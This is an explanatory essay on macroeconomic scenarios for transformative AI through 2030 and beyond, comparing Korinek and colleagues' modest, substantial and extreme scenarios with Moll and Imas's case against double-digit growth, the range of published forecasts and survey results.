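*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to describe three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, published the paper in September. The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to them.

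### How automated tasks become GDP

The central formula has four parts:

productivity gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI affects × share of those done with AI × saving on each

In the middle scenario, workers receive 60% of income, AI affects 30% of their tasks, and firms use it 40% of the time. Costs fall by 36%, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 gives 0.032, a productivity gain of about 3%.

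GDP rises by 8.3%, however, and most of the difference comes from extra capital. When software takes over a contract review, the money that paid the lawyer goes to whoever owns the machines, so building more machines becomes profitable. The capital stock is 13.8% larger than without AI, which adds roughly five percentage points to GDP. Higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. If AI had helped the lawyer instead of replacing her, the productivity gain would have been about the same, but firms would have needed fewer new machines and GDP would have risen less.

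### The three scenarios

The first five rows of the table are assumptions about 2030, and the rest are results. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
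| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of tasks and did about a tenth of the work on them, or 1.4% of all work. By 2030, AI's share of all work rises to 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. The extreme scenario, at 30%, therefore requires about a twentyfold increase in three and a half years.

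The extreme scenario also requires enormous investment. In the model, the capital stock is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, so a 56% larger stock requires extra capital worth about two years of GDP, nearly all of it built after mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than past saving rates would allow. They argue that investors around the world finance computing equipment and that companies can build it in a year or two. If capital responds only a third as strongly, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9% lower than without AI.

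Growth of 15% would also not last in this model, because AI can do only cognitive work, which makes up 62% of labour. Under the extreme scenario's other assumptions, the paper's full-employment formula implies that output would be about 2.35 times its level without AI once AI did all cognitive work. Growing at 15% a year, the economy would reach that level a little over four years after 2030. Even if AI did all this work at no cost, output would be less than six times as high. Growth would then slow unless AI also took over physical work or greatly sped up research. In Roodman's equation, by contrast, each increase in output leads to faster growth.

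### What the scenarios assume about research

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research. If GDP is 5% higher, research spending is too, and new ideas then add at most 1.05% a year to productivity, up from 1%. They use the modern American estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. If research spending stayed that much higher, the stock would eventually be about 10% larger.

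In the model, better ideas don't improve AI itself. The assumed gain per task already includes any self-improvement by AI systems, so the model cannot produce an explosion driven by research. Korinek also co-authored the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which such an explosion is possible. His paper with Jones describes its research effects as a likely lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

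Historical growth rates could matter here because a long acceleration would suggest a stronger feedback loop between output and ideas than the paper assumes. But unless AI increases research much faster than it increases GDP, even a strong loop has little time to affect growth before 2030. Historical growth rates should therefore affect a forecast for 2060 much more than one for 2030.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

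Moll and Imas published their case against double-digit growth in the same month. They expect AI capabilities to explode but the economy to respond slowly. Their baseline is 4% to 5% growth over the next 10 to 15 years, close to the 5.4% in Anthropic's substantial scenario. They say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

They suggest thinking first about how much richer people will be. Doubling the size of an economy in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase in the same time takes 16.6%. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling on time would require about 6% a year for the next ten. Thinking this way is a useful check on casual predictions of 15% growth, but finding a tenfold increase hard to imagine is not evidence against it.

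Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. They argue that, in practice, double-digit growth would require five conditions to hold at the same time. The numerical examples below are illustrative and not theirs.

If AI eventually doubles output, its effect on annual growth depends on how quickly automation spreads across the economy. It adds about 15% a year if the change takes five years, and 2.3% if it takes thirty. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* points out that fewer than one in five US business establishments use AI, and that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. But growth could be fast even if automation is only partial. In Epoch AI's GATE model, world output grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

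**Continued spending on what AI produces.** Suppose half of all spending goes on services that AI makes ten times as productive and the other half on care work that AI can't do. If people want the two in fixed proportions and workers can move freely, output rises by 82%. AI's services then account for only 9% of spending, so another tenfold improvement adds 9% to output. But people may not want fixed proportions. They may also start buying new kinds of things, as they have since 1800, and AI may be able to make many of them.

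Extra output needs buyers, including firms willing to invest. Suppose AI lets an economy produce 130 instead of 100, and the extra 30 goes to owners of capital, who spend half of it. Unless firms invest the other 15, sales rise only to 115. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, however, firms want to build far more capital than people would normally save for. The economy would then have too little saving rather than too few buyers, and growth would be limited by how fast it could build.

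**No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** If attacks wiped out 3% of output in a year when the economy would have grown by 10%, actual growth would be 6.7%. Losing the same 3% every year would reduce growth only in the first year, because each later year would be compared with one that had suffered the same loss. To reduce growth from 10% to 5% for five years, the losses would have to rise to about a fifth of output by the fifth year. Losses that large are possible, but they would take a much larger disaster than a steady stream of costly attacks, and better defences could limit the damage.

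AI could cause explosive technological progress by automating research. If ideas get harder to find at the rate estimated for America, research effort must grow by about 15% a year for technology to grow by 5% a year. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast for long, but the number of AI researchers might, since the computing power used for leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. It is unclear how much of research would still depend on slow experiments and physical work.

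Moll and Imas probably go too far in requiring all five. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15% even though research contributes almost nothing and AI does no physical work. But rapid automation and heavy investment both seem necessary for double-digit growth within 15 years, and the extreme scenario has to assume both.

Moll and Imas have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Anthropic's extreme scenario is close to that limit. Growth of 12% would contradict Moll and Imas's published view, but they could still win the bet.

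### How far apart the forecasts are

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists many of them. Daron Acemoglu's estimate is 0.07 points a year, the OECD's range from 0.25 to 1.3, and Goldman Sachs's is 1.5. The high end includes a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh with 18% growth and the GATE model with 30%.

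These numbers are not directly comparable because some refer to productivity and others to GDP, which also rises when firms add capital. The 18% and 30% figures are total growth rates, although Cunningham's table lists them as additional growth. They also depend on particular assumptions. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

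Forecasters who use the same formula can disagree by a factor of ten. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% |
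| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply together. None of the inputs concerns long-run economic history, so knowing the growth rate before 1500 would not resolve this disagreement.

Surveys give a narrower range. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. In every group, the median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists put the chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%. The survey ended in February 2026, so it does not reflect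 the AI systems released since then.

When asked to assume such rapid progress, respondents still expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Disagreement about AI capabilities explained just 5.2% of the variation in forecasts, so people who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree widely about growth. This is a reason to examine adoption, investment and spending, the subjects of Moll and Imas's first three conditions.

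Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario. But the survey is better evidence of public disagreement about AI than of future growth, because only 3,259 people answered every question needed for this calculation, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it.

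Many economists who don't forecast explosive growth still consider a very large transformation possible. On 13 July, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised it, and sixteen Nobel laureates were among the first 200 or so signatories. Axios reported later that week that the number of signatories was approaching 2,000.

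The four-sentence statement begins with the warning that "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The signatories then describe a transformation that "could" follow, name large-scale job losses and higher living standards as possible results, and call for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. They give no growth rate or probability, so an economist who expects 4% growth could sign it as readily as one who expects 15%.

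### What recent growth can show

US GDP grew by 2.4% in 2025, according to the survey results quoted by Marginal Revolution, slightly above the 2% that Korinek and colleagues assume without AI. This is weak evidence of any AI effect, because GDP growth also depends on hours worked, and building data centres adds to GDP before anyone uses them productively.

Productivity growth would be a better measure, but AI's contribution so far should be hard to detect. With the paper's estimates for mid-2026, the formula gives a total gain since 2024 of 0.25% to 0.4%, or little more than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Productivity can easily vary by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons. Firms may also spend time and money reorganising before AI raises their output, which could lower measured productivity at first.

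Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. By 2030, annual productivity growth is 1.2% in the modest scenario, 2.3% in the substantial one and 7.3% in the extreme one, compared with 1.0% without AI. A few years of data should therefore be enough to recognise the extreme scenario, but it might never be possible to distinguish the modest one from no effect.

GDP could also be a poor measure of how much better off people are. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that we should often prefer a possible future in which GDP grows more slowly over one in which it grows faster. Low measured growth would therefore not prove that AI had changed little, though it would still be evidence against a forecast of explosive GDP growth.

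### Forecasts for 2040 and for the century

Moll and Imas explicitly make no claim about 2080 or 2100, while Davidson's 2021 estimate of at least a 10% chance of explosive growth covers the whole century. Both could be right. If growth was 2% in 2025 and doubled every ten years, it would reach 4% in 2035 and 5.7% in 2040, consistent with Moll and Imas's view of the next 15 years. It would then pass 10% around 2048 and reach an explosive 30% around 2064, well before 2100.

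These forecasts conflict directly with predictions of very fast growth soon. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30% or more in the decade ahead. They also cite Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to expect the economy to double in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as doubling every year. Growth of 5% in 2040 would contradict these predictions but would be only weak evidence about growth in 2070.
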